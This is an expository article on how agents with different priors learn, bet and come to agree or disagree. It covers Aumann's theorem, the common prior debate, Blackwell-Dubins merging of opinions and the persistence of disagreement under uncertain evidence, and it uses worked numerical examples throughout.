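# Agents with different models of the same world: how they learn, trade and decide together

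## Models, priors and the kinds of disagreement

An agent here is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, such as a person or a firm. Agents who share an environment can hold different beliefs about how it works. Two forecasters may give different chances of rain from the same weather chart, and investors may value a company differently after reading the same accounts. Probability theory describes how agents should change their beliefs as evidence comes in. Economics covers what happens when they trade, and decision theory covers how they can agree on a joint action when they disagree about its likely results. The three fields share a few concepts, and one example can introduce most of them.

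### Ana, Ben and the odds

In each round, either state A or state B occurs. Ana is sure that the probability of A is 0.7 in every round, whatever happened before. Ben is sure that it is 0.4. The true probability is 0.6.

Ana's belief is a model, which is a probability distribution over everything the agents may observe, including the next round and whole sequences of rounds. The sequence A, A, B has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 under Ana's model and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 under Ben's. A model's likelihood is the probability of the evidence under that model. Dividing the likelihood of Ana's model by that of Ben's gives the likelihood ratio, about 1.53, which measures how strongly those three rounds favour Ana's model over Ben's.

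An agent need not be sure of a single model. Cleo, who watches the same rounds, thinks that either Ana or Ben has it right and gives each an even chance. These probabilities over models, before she sees a given piece of evidence, are her prior. The probabilities she holds afterwards are her posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

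Cleo starts at odds of 1 to 1 between Ana's model and Ben's. If the first round produces A, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so her odds become 1.75 to 1 in favour of Ana's model, a posterior probability of 1.75/2.75, or about 0.64. Her probability of A in the next round rises from 0.55 to about 0.59. If the first round produces B instead, the ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and her probability for Ana's model falls to one third. Ana and Ben never update their probabilities for the two models, because each gives the other's model probability zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

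Over a long run Cleo's odds drift in one direction, and relative entropy, also known as Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives the speed. It is the average log-likelihood that a model loses per observation against the true one. With natural logarithms, the loss for Ana's model is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

and the same sum with Ben's chances comes to about 0.081. Ana's error is half the size of Ben's (0.1 against 0.2), but her model loses less than a third as much per round. The gap between the two losses, about 0.0585, is the average amount by which the logarithm of Cleo's odds moves towards Ana's model in each round. If A occurs in 60 of the first 100 rounds, her odds reach roughly 348 to 1. She is then almost certain of a model that is false, because the true one was never on her list. A set of hypotheses with that defect is a misspecified model.

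### What talking can remove

People disagree for different reasons, and it matters which, because conversation cures some disagreements and leaves others alone.

The easiest kind of disagreement to resolve comes from different information. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely. Each privately makes one toss; one sees heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are now 2/3 and 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, both can work out that the tosses so far came to one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they can't infer the evidence from the number alone, since someone who saw three heads and a tail would also arrive at 2/3. A single exchange may then not be enough to bring them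 to agreement.

Agents can also consider the same models but start with different priors. Dan, like Cleo, considers only the models 0.7 and 0.4, but he starts at odds of 9 to 1 against Ana's model, 0.7, while Cleo starts at even odds. After ten rounds with six As, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8 for both of them, so Cleo gives Ana's model a probability of 64 per cent and Dan gives it 17. They have seen the same rounds and have no more evidence to share. Cleo can tell Dan that she started at even odds, but he has no reason to move unless he thinks her starting point somehow tracks how often A occurs. After a hundred rounds with 60 As, they are at 99.7 and 97.5 per cent. The ratio between their odds is still nine to one, but it now makes little difference to their forecasts. This is a simple case of merging of opinions, the process by which forecasts come together as shared evidence grows.

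Agents may also work with different sets of models. Ana's and Ben's sets each contain one model. Talking can then introduce a possibility the other agent had not considered, which it cannot do when only the priors differ. But Bayes' rule provides no way to add the new model. A model that starts with probability zero stays there, so an agent who wants to admit a new one has to revise the prior by some other means. This case is close to the previous one, since Ana could also be described as having both models in her set and giving Ben's zero probability. The case in which each agent models only part of the environment is harder and raises further problems.

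### Aumann's theorem

The common prior assumption is that all agents would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Under this assumption, every disagreement comes from differences in information and can be resolved by sharing it. When the assumption fails, the agents have heterogeneous priors, meaning their probabilities differ even when their information is the same.

By Aumann's theorem, if two people have the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for an event, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, knows that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. A public announcement that both trust produces common knowledge.

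Aumann gives a four-state example to show that knowing each other's posteriors is not enough to make two people agree. It can be restated with two fair coin tosses. Cleo sees the first coin, and Dan hears only whether at least one coin came up heads. Each then estimates the probability that the coins match.

| Coins | What Cleo sees | What Dan hears | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | heads | at least one head | yes |
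| Heads, tails | heads | at least one head | no |
| Tails, heads | tails | at least one head | no |
| Tails, tails | tails | no heads | yes |

Suppose both coins landed heads. Cleo's probability for a match is 1/2, as it would be whatever she saw. Dan's is 1/3, because one of his three equally likely remaining cases is a match. Cleo saw a head, so she knows what Dan heard and can work out his probability. Dan knows that Cleo's is always 1/2. They disagree even though each knows the other's probability. The theorem does not apply because Dan does not know that Cleo knows his. For all he knows, the first coin was tails, and in that case Cleo could not tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

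Dan and Cleo now announce their probabilities in turn. Dan announces 1/3, which publicly rules out two tails. Cleo announces that she is still at 1/2. If she had seen tails, she would now be certain that the coins differ, so Dan learns that the first coin was heads and moves to 1/2 as well.

Aumann published the general proof "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial. The proof starts from the true state and adds every state that Cleo cannot rule out, then every state that Dan could not rule out in any of those, and keeps alternating between them until there are no new states to add. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains all of the resulting set, P. P divides into cells, one for each thing that Cleo might have observed within it. If her posterior q for an event E is common knowledge, it is the same in every cell, so the probability of E together with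 a cell is q times the probability of that cell. Adding up the cells gives q = p(E | P), where p is her prior. Dan has the same prior, so the same argument over his cells shows that his posterior is also p(E | P), and therefore equal to hers.

That final step fails without a common prior. The sums still work, but they give p(E | P) under Cleo's prior and p(E | P) under Dan's, and these two need not be equal. Suppose Dan's prior puts 0.4 on two heads and 0.2 on each of the other outcomes, and each knows the other's prior. Dan hears that there is at least one head and announces 1/2. Cleo also announces 1/2. Dan concludes that the first coin was heads and moves to 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Cleo understands why he moved and stays at 1/2. Ana and Ben have no private information, so their 0.7 and 0.4 can be common knowledge from the first day without giving either of them a reason to change.

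### Must rational agents share a prior?

Much of the economics of information depends on the common prior assumption, including the no-trade theorem, by which private information alone gives agents with a common prior no reason to bet with each other. Bayes' rule does not settle whether rationality requires a common prior, because it only determines how agents update the beliefs they start with.

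The game theorist John Harsanyi made the classic argument for a common prior. As Aumann reports it, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. The argument is strong because if Ana and Ben have seen the same rounds and reasoned equally well, neither evidence nor logic explains the difference between their probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and it is hard to see what would justify relying on whatever does. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, notes that Harsanyi also proposed criteria for finding the right prior, such as simplicity and the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to cases when there is no reason to favor any of them.

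Hédoin objects that such criteria fail when the uncertain event depends on other people. For example, the right probability that a price will rise depends on what other traders believe, so Ana can sensibly apply the principle of indifference only if she expects Ben and the other traders to apply it too. That expectation is itself a subjective judgement. Hédoin also criticises Aumann's 1998 defence of the common prior assumption. Aumann showed that agents have a common prior if they always have the same probabilities when they have the same information, and if they update by Bayes' rule. Hédoin points out that the first condition is nearly the same as the assumption it is meant to support.

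The assumption of common priors also has a practical defence. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* describes the worry that if theorists may choose a different prior for every agent, they can explain any outcome. His *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that this worry is exaggerated. In any case, it concerns how to keep a theory disciplined and has little bearing on what a rational agent may believe.

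On the other side, Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal tastes but resist personal probabilities. The standard theory of rational choice, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both an agent's utilities and its probabilities from that agent's own choices, and it doesn't require either to be the same for everyone. A defender of common priors can reply that tastes can't be true or false, whereas Ana and Ben can't both be right about A. That seems fair, but it shows only that at least one of them is mistaken, and a mistaken belief can still be rational.

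Morris's strongest argument against common priors is that, by Aumann's theorem, they would make public disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time. Aumann conceded in his 1976 paper that his result might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, though not conclusive evidence, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, also weakens the argument. Besides a common prior, Aumann's proof requires it to be common knowledge what that prior is, that everyone updates by Bayes' rule, that everyone updates only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman relaxes these assumptions one at a time and in each case finds agents who have a common prior but openly disagree. Two scientists who still disagree after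 twenty years of argument may therefore have the same prior and only be unsure how the other reasons.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, doubts that the common prior assumption has a definite meaning. A prior might be what the agents believed at some earlier date, but a Bayesian has no particular reason to expect that they agreed then. Or the agents may have only their present beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs, and the prior is a device the theorist uses to represent them. In that case the agents never held the prior, and it makes no sense to require that they held the same one. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, add that the usual reasons for treating the theorist's model as common knowledge do not justify supposing that the agents have a prior over its states at all. Aumann's answer, in Hédoin's account, is that the earlier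 stage can be hypothetical, since axiomatic arguments often rely on situations that never existed.

*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) gives a better answer because it needs no earlier stage. It uses an example from Gul. Cleo knows whether it is raining. Dan does not, and his probability for rain is either 0.4 or 0.5. Cleo cannot tell which, and thinks the two equally likely whether it is raining or dry. All of this is common knowledge. No single prior could produce these beliefs. Cleo treats Dan's probability as independent of the weather, so under a shared prior the chance of rain would have to be the same in both cases, but it is 0.4 in one and 0.5 in the other. Yet there is no event for which Cleo's and Dan's probabilities are common knowledge and differ, so Aumann's theorem does not rule out a common prior here.

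A bet does detect it. Take an asset with these payments:

| | Dan's probability for rain is 0.4 | Dan's probability for rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| Dry | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Cleo expects 0.11 from it, whether it rains or not. Dan expects 0.12, whichever of the two probabilities he holds. If she sells it to him for 0.115, each expects to gain 0.005, and both know this. Bonanno and Nehring prove that two agents have no such open disagreement, about expected values or probabilities, if and only if they satisfy a weak form of the common prior assumption. This lets us interpret the assumption in terms of present beliefs, but it does not show that rational agents must satisfy it.

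We also need a standard for judging Cleo and Dan's bet, and we use Pareto optimality. An outcome or policy is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Unless stated otherwise, each agent uses their own beliefs to judge whether an alternative would make them better or worse off.

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues for common priors by considering where priors come from. It imagines each agent before they have a prior, uncertain which one they will get. The agent's beliefs at that point are a pre-prior, and different agents may have different pre-priors. Hanson requires only that each agent's prior match the beliefs they would reach by starting from their pre-prior and learning which prior each agent received. He calls this condition pre-rationality.

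Pre-rationality is a stricter condition than it looks. Suppose Ana's prior for A is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4, and Ana thinks that temperament is a genetic lottery that could as easily have swapped their priors, however likely A really is. Then learning who got which prior gives her no information about A, so her pre-prior must give A the same chance under either allocation. But pre-rationality requires that chance to be 0.7 under the actual allocation and 0.4 under the swapped one. To keep her 0.7, she has to believe that she would have been inclined to favour A only in worlds where A really was more likely, and that Ben's inclinations had no such link with the truth except through hers. Hanson gives the example of two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can attribute the difference to ordinary inheritance, because the genes a person inherits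 do not depend on the size of the universe.

Ana can respond in two ways. She can claim that her prior has a privileged origin, which is consistent but hard to square with what biology teaches about siblings. If she cites her better education, Hanson would count that as information she could share with Ben. Her other option is to reject pre-rationality, arguing that the agent without a prior never existed and that any verdict on where her prior came from must itself start from some prior. This second response seems open to a strict Bayesian, but it is uncomfortable, since few people would go on trusting a conviction after learning that an experimenter had planted it at random. The argument has had little uptake. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson counted 17 citations twelve years after publication.

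According to *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), economists usually justify assuming a common prior by arguing that people who share enough experience will come to agree, whatever they believed at first. The three economists doubt this. They give the example of an economist who is convinced that subsidies have no effect on investment, and who therefore tends to read a study that finds an effect as a sign of bad data. The argument from learning does at least replace a question about rationality with one that can be answered mathematically: what evidence would two agents need to see, and what would their priors need to have in common, for their beliefs to converge?

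## How shared evidence brings different beliefs together

Ana and Ben never learn, because each is certain of a single value for the chance of A. Ella and Finn watch the same rounds but are unsure of that chance. Ella starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, while Finn expects A to be common.

A Beta distribution can describe both priors. Beta(a, b) gives a chance p a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Ella's prior is Beta(1,1), which is flat, and Finn's is Beta(8,2), which peaks at 7/8. After s As in t rounds, Bayes' rule turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + s, b + t − s), and the agent's probability of A in the next round is

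(a + s) / (a + b + t)

Finn therefore starts with the beliefs Ella would have after seeing seven As and one B. Those eight imaginary rounds affect his beliefs a good deal at first but very little after a thousand real ones.

| Rounds | As | Ella's forecast | Finn's forecast | Gap for the next round | Largest gap for any future event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.54 |
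| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.618 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

The last column gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between Ella's and Finn's probabilities for any event in the rest of the sequence. It shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, more slowly than the gap between their probabilities for the next round. After a thousand rounds they almost agree about the next one, but Finn puts the probability that the long-run frequency of A is above 0.601 at about 0.53, while Ella puts it at 0.47.

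Careful people can easily start from different Beta priors. The QuantEcon economics lecture *Speculative Behavior with Bayesian Learning* recounts Morris's observation that statisticians use both Beta(1,1) and Beta(0.5,0.5) to express complete ignorance of a chance. He saw no reason to call either more rational. After 60 As in 100 rounds, the forecasts from these two priors differ by only 0.001.

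### Savage's claim and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem

Savage (1972) made the classic claim about this kind of learning in *Foundations of Statistics*. His agent gives some probability to each hypothesis on a list. Under each hypothesis, the observations are independent and identically distributed. Each observation raises the log likelihood ratio of the true hypothesis to a rival, on average, by the relative entropy between them, which is positive unless the two make identical predictions. By the law of large numbers, the odds on the truth then grow without limit. Savage concluded that, given enough relevant data, "the person is almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth", and that the person knows this in advance.

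Savage used the result to explain how science can rest on personal probabilities. If two people both become convinced of the truth, they also come to agree. But each can become convinced of the truth only if it is among the models they consider. Cleo, who considered only 0.7 and 0.4, became almost certain of a false model.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about merging opinions that doesn't require a list of hypotheses or independent observations. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states and proves it. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two agents assign to infinite sequences of observations after averaging over everything they consider possible. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then the total variation distance between the agents' forecasts shrinks to zero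 with probability one under Q. If absolute continuity holds in both directions, neither agent rules out anything the other thinks possible, and both are certain that their opinions will merge.

Ella and Finn meet the condition in both directions, as do Cleo and Dan. Ana and Ben agree that every finite run of As and Bs is possible, but they don't meet the condition, because Ana is certain that the long-run frequency of A will be 0.7 and Ben is certain that it won't be.

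### Why the likelihood ratio settles

The proof uses the probability Finn gave to the outcomes of all rounds so far, divided by the probability Ella gave to them. Each new round multiplies this ratio by Finn's forecast for what happened divided by Ella's. If the ratio settles at a positive number, the multipliers must approach one, so the two forecasts for what happens approach each other.

For Ella and Finn the ratio is 0.84 after 60 As in 100 rounds and 0.81 after 600 in 1,000. If the frequency of As stays at 0.6, the ratio approaches 0.806, Finn's prior density at 0.6 divided by Ella's. The ratio of Ana's probability to Ben's never settles, and it exceeds 10^25 after 600 As in 1,000 rounds.

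From Ella's point of view, her ratio with Finn behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Suppose she gives A in the next round probability p and Finn gives it q. She then expects the ratio to change by a factor of

p × q/p + (1−p) × (1−q)/(1−p) = q + (1−q) = 1

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. If it cannot fall below zero, it settles at some limit with probability one. It cannot keep swinging between two levels, because a gambler could then profit from a fair game by buying at the lower level and selling at the higher.

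The limit could still be zero, and then the argument about multipliers fails. Ben, for instance, expects the ratio of Ana's probability to his own to shrink towards zero, which can happen while their forecasts stay 0.3 apart. But if Finn's model is absolutely continuous with respect to Ella's, the limit is positive with probability one under Finn's model. The full proof extends the argument from the next round to the whole future.

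The theorem does not specify how fast beliefs converge. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior, drawing 80 true probabilities from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 observations, the total variation distance between their beliefs still averaged 0.30. In the slowest cases, the true probability was below 0.004, which the optimist had initially considered extremely unlikely.

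Some observations move the agents' beliefs further apart. Suppose one of five numbered cards lies face down. Ella thinks all five are equally likely, while Finn rules out card 1, gives card 5 a probability of 0.4 and gives the others 0.2 each. The distance between their beliefs, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is 0.2. They then learn whether the number is below 3. If it is, Finn is sure of card 2 and Ella gives it a probability of one half, so the distance rises to 0.5. If it isn't, the distance falls to about 0.17. Before they find out, Ella expects the distance to rise to 0.30 on average, and Finn expects it to rise to 0.23.

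### In whose probability the result holds

"With probability one" refers to an agent's own probabilities, and the agent may be wrong. Gail, for example, is certain that the chance of A is below one half and considers all values in that range equally likely. Her model is absolutely continuous with respect to Ella's, but Ella's is not absolutely continuous with respect to hers. Gail is therefore certain that their forecasts will merge, while Ella gives merging only an even chance. If the true chance is 0.6, Ella's forecast approaches 0.6 and Gail's stays just below 0.5. This is consistent with the theorem, because Gail gave zero probability to the kind of sequence that occurs.

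The theorem does not cover Ella and Finn when the true chance is exactly 0.6. Both spread their probability over a continuum, so each gives zero probability to any exact value, and a result that holds with probability one can fail at that value. Their beliefs still merge because, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, both posteriors approach the same narrow bell curve around the observed frequency.

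Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, describe a second interpretation of the theorem. Let Q be the process that generates the data and P one agent's beliefs. The agent's forecasts become accurate if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. When the chance of A is fixed, this means that the agent must give positive probability to the exact value of that chance. No weaker condition is enough, because Pomatto and colleagues show that if P gives every finite history positive probability and merges with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P.

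In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version that does not depend on either agent's probabilities. If two people keep forecasting the whole future, either their forecasts converge or at least one of them is discredited. Vovk counts a forecaster as discredited when someone betting at that forecaster's odds could grow rich without limit and never risk going into debt. In our example, both Ana and Ben are discredited.

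### Agreeing about the next rounds, the whole future and the cause

Ella's forecast for the next round approaches the true probability of 0.6, but her forecast of the whole future never approaches the true one. The true model assigns probability one to the long-run frequency being exactly 0.6, while hers assigns it probability zero, so the total variation distance between the two models stays at one however many rounds she observes.

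*Weak and strong merging of opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of merging. Merging is strong when forecasts of the whole future converge, as in the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, and weak when forecasts converge for any fixed number of coming rounds. Ella merges strongly with Finn but only weakly with the truth.

Two agents can also merge weakly with each other without ever merging strongly. Hugo thinks that the chance of A in round n is 0.7 + 0.2/√n, which is 0.9 in round 1, 0.72 in round 100 and 0.702 in round 10,000. His forecasts for the next ten or next thousand rounds approach Ana's, but the small differences add up over an infinite future. We can score round n by taking 1 for A or 0 for B, subtracting 0.7, and dividing by √n. Ana is certain that the total score after n rounds, divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, will settle at 0, while Hugo is certain that it will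 settle at 0.2. If Hugo's extra term were 0.2/n, it would fade fast enough for strong merging. A theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 implies that the two merge strongly exactly when the squared differences between their chances of A have a finite sum.

Weak merging is enough for an agent whose decisions depend on the near future. Lehrer and Smorodinsky relax the requirement further in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, asking only that forecasts of near-future events agree at almost all dates.

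Even strong merging concerns only what the agents can observe. Suppose the device that produces the rounds came from one of two factories, whose devices behave identically. Ella gives the first factory a probability of 0.9 and Finn gives it 0.2. Their forecasts merge as before, but no number of rounds will change what they think about the factory. Savage's argument excludes this case because it assumes that different hypotheses predict different observations. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, argue that the hidden cause is often what matters. Economists judging a policy want to know its effects, and they may disagree about these even when they agree on what future studies will report. Such disagreement can also last when agents are uncertain about what the evidence means.

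### Agents who must predict each other

So far, the agents' actions have not affected what they see. In a repeated game, each player sees the others' actions, which depend on what the others expect. Kalai and Lehrer applied the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to repeated games in 1993. Miller and Sanchirico explain and criticise that work in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996).

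Each player has a belief about the other players' strategies and chooses a strategy that is best given that belief. A strategy is a rule that selects an action after every possible history of play. Together, the players' strategies determine the true probability of every course of play. Kalai and Lehrer do not require the players to start with the same beliefs, but they assume that the true probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs. This means that each player assigns positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. The players then learn to predict the actual course of play. Since each player responds optimally to nearly correct forecasts, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

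A simpler condition, the "grain of truth", is enough for this result. It requires each player to give the true probabilities of play some positive weight, however small. This takes more than open-mindedness, because there are uncountably many possibilities and a player can give positive weight to only countably many of them. Miller and Sanchirico object that the players must therefore know a great deal before the game begins, since they need a countable list that contains the truth.

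John Nachbar raised a further objection: even if the players agree on such a list, it may not include the best reply to the strategies on it. Suppose Ella and Finn each choose A or B in every round. Ella wins if their choices match, and Finn wins if they differ. Each has a list of fixed rules that the other might be using, such as "alternate" or "copy the other's last choice", and gives every rule on it some probability. If each player's actual rule were on the other's list, both would eventually predict the other's choices almost perfectly. Both would then win nearly every round, which is impossible, so at least one of them must be using a rule that is not on the other's list. Tossing a coin would avoid the contradiction, but a player who expects any pattern in the other's choices can do better by using that pattern.

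Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but Nachbar's objection casts doubt on how often players who choose their strategies well can also hold the beliefs the theorem requires.

### How much the agents must already agree

Miller and Sanchirico give another proof of the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, which uses bets to show how much absolute continuity demands. Whenever two agents' probabilities for some event differ by more than a fixed amount, they can make a bet from which each expects to win one unit. Ana and Ben can do so in every round: Ben pays Ana 3 if A occurs, and she pays him 3.67 if B occurs. If disagreements of that size never stop, neither do the bets. By the law of large numbers, each agent is certain to win one unit per bet on average in the long run. Each is thus certain of something that the other considers impossible, which violates absolute continuity. (With a true chance of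 0.6, Ana wins about a third of a unit per round, and both are wrong.)

The proof also shows that absolute continuity rules out lasting disagreement from the start. The agents must already agree about the limit of every average, frequency or other statistic that either is sure will settle down. A prior that looks open-minded can fail this condition. For example, treating all 1,024 possible results of ten rounds as equally likely, and doing the same for any number of rounds, amounts to certainty that the rounds are independent and that A and B are equally frequent in the long run.

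Miller and Sanchirico also describe a prior as a tree, with a probability of A attached to every possible history. The first ten rounds involve 1,023 such probabilities. Bayes' rule does not require the probability after one history to resemble the probability after any other, so it gives no general reason for two agents' trees to become more alike in later rounds. Their follow-up, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), proves that two priors drawn at random almost surely have no chance of merging, even weakly. Almost surely, each prior assigns probability one to a set of sequences to which the other assigns probability zero.

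This is a strong result about the space of all priors, but people do not draw their priors at random from it. They share habits of thought, and some of these are enough to make their beliefs merge. One is the belief that the order of the results carries no information. Savage presents a theorem by Bruno de Finetti showing that anyone who believes this about an endless series of rounds must reason as Ella does, as if the rounds were independent with an unknown chance of A. Two such agents satisfy absolute continuity as long as their priors rule out the same sets of values for that chance. Miller and Sanchirico accept that the condition is reasonable in cases like this. They conclude that theorists should state such restrictions openly and base them on evidence about how people think, instead of presenting them as technicalities.

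The Blackwell-Dubins theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Savage knew of no argument that rationality requires this and left it out of his axioms. Without it, as Pomatto and colleagues show, two models can assign the same probability to every finite history and still differ about the infinite future. If one agent's beliefs are an average of the two models and another agent holds just one of them, the first agent's beliefs will never merge with the second's, even though the second's are absolutely continuous with respect to the first's. This is because no finite amount of evidence favours either model.

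David Freedman's examples from the 1960s show that learning can fail even when observations are independent and the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. Suppose each round produces a whole number instead of A or B. As Acemoglu and colleagues describe the examples, an agent with such a prior may still end up with forecasts far from those of someone who knows the truth. Two distributions can count as close while differing greatly on very large, rare numbers, and the agent's posterior may depend heavily on those differences. With only two possible results there are no such rare values, so a prior like Ella's is safe. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found a similar failure in a more ordinary problem, estimating the centre of a set of measurements when the distribution of the errors is unknown.

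## Why disagreement can survive unlimited evidence

Iris and Jonas want to know whether a subsidy raises investment. They read the same endless series of studies, each with a positive or negative result. Iris starts with a probability of 1/3 that the subsidy works, and Jonas with 2/3.

Suppose both agents are certain that each study has a 75 per cent chance of giving the right answer. A positive result then multiplies each agent's odds that the subsidy works by 3, and a negative result divides them by 3. If most studies are positive in the long run, the odds grow without limit and both agents become certain that the subsidy works. This is Savage's argument, and in their 2016 paper Acemoglu and colleagues drop only the assumption that the agents are certain about the 75 per cent.

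### What a long-run frequency reveals

An agent who is unsure how reliable the studies are has two probability densities for the long-run share of positive results. One applies if the subsidy works and the other if it fails. After enough studies, both agents know the share, ρ, and each one's beliefs approach

odds that the subsidy works = prior odds × f_works(ρ) / f_fails(ρ)

where f_works(ρ) and f_fails(ρ) are the densities that the agent gave to ρ in advance.

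The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If each study is positive with chance p, the probability of a particular series with r positives among n studies is p^r × (1−p)^(n−r), whether or not the subsidy works. The agent averages this quantity over p twice, using one density for the case where the subsidy works and another for the case where it doesn't. As n grows, the quantity narrows to a spike at p = ρ, so each average is approximately the area under the spike times the density at ρ. The area is the same in both cases, so it cancels.

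An infinite series of studies is therefore only as informative as one observation, the value of ρ. If both densities are positive at that value, their ratio is finite and the prior always matters. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because what the agents can observe fits more than one answer to their question.

In a simple case, the long-run share of positive studies can only be 0.3 or 0.7. Both agents think a share of 0.7 has probability 0.9 if the subsidy works and 0.1 if it fails. When they learn that the share is 0.7, they each multiply their odds that the subsidy works by 9, so Iris ends at a probability of 0.82 and Jonas at 0.95. They now agree that 70 per cent of future studies will be positive, in line with the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, but no further study can bring them closer on whether the subsidy works.

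The gap in this case is small, and it shrinks as the agents become surer of how the studies work. With 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, they end at 0.98 and 0.995. But Acemoglu and colleagues show that in other cases, agents who are almost certain what the evidence means can still end up disagreeing substantially.

### Why each expects the other to fail

In their main example, with numbers filled in, Iris is 99 per cent sure that the chance of a correct result is within 0.005 of 0.74, and Jonas is 99 per cent sure that it is within 0.005 of 0.76. Each assigns the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that the studies are uninformative, in which case every share of positive results is equally likely whether or not the subsidy works.

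Suppose the share settles at 0.74. Iris gave that value a density of about 99 if the subsidy works and 0.01 if it fails, so her odds that it works rise by a factor of about 9,900. Jonas expected 0.76 or 0.24, so his model can explain 0.74 only if the studies are uninformative. He gave it a density of 0.01 in both cases, so his odds do not change. The table gives their limiting probabilities that the subsidy works, to within 0.001.

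| Long-run share of positives | Iris | Jonas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.76 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

As the uncertainty shrinks, the limiting gap between their beliefs is at least 1/3 whatever the share turns out to be. Yet before reading anything, Iris gives herself a 99 per cent chance of learning the truth. She gives Jonas about one chance in 10,000, because he learns it only if the share is close to 0.76 or 0.24, where her model puts almost no probability. Jonas thinks the same about her. Their beliefs start 1/3 apart, and each expects them to end about 5/9 apart.

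The disagreement can persist even when the agents are more confident. The 1 per cent can shrink towards zero, and 0.74 and 0.76 can move towards each other, as long as the two narrow bands do not overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every model in which agents know how reliable the evidence is has neighbouring models in which their uncertainty is as small as one likes, but both are nearly certain that a substantial disagreement will last. To expect agreement, Iris must be confident that Jonas will also learn the truth, and a small difference between their models is enough to destroy that confidence.

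The theorem shows only that some small doubts have this effect. If Iris and Jonas both centred their beliefs on 0.75 and had the same densities, each would expect the other to learn too, and they would end up almost agreeing. Lasting disagreement of this size needs both uncertainty about the evidence and a difference in how the agents interpret it.

### Surprises and tails

Whether disagreement lasts also depends on what an agent concludes from a surprising frequency. Suppose Iris now expects studies to be right 70 per cent of the time and Jonas expects 90 per cent, and each allows for a small error in that figure. Both start at even odds that the subsidy works. The share of positive results settles at 0.7. For Jonas, this is 0.2 below what he expected if the subsidy works and 0.6 above what he expected if it fails. He therefore has to compare the probabilities of two errors in his 90 per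 cent figure, one three times as large as the other.

If he thinks errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smaller error is about nine million times as likely as the larger one. With half that standard deviation, it is about 10^28 times as likely. As his expectations become more precise, he becomes more confident that the subsidy works and ends up agreeing with Iris. But if the density of errors in his model falls with the square of their size, the smaller error is nine times as likely however precise his expectations are, so his probability that the subsidy works stops at 0.9 while Iris approaches certainty.

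Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. In this family of models, agreement survives a small amount of uncertainty if the tails of the distribution, meaning its probabilities for large errors, fall off exponentially or faster, as in the normal distribution. It breaks down if the tails are polynomial, as in the Pareto and t-distributions. Polynomial tails can arise from ordinary assumptions, since someone who thinks that errors are normal but doesn't know their variance can end up with a t-distribution.

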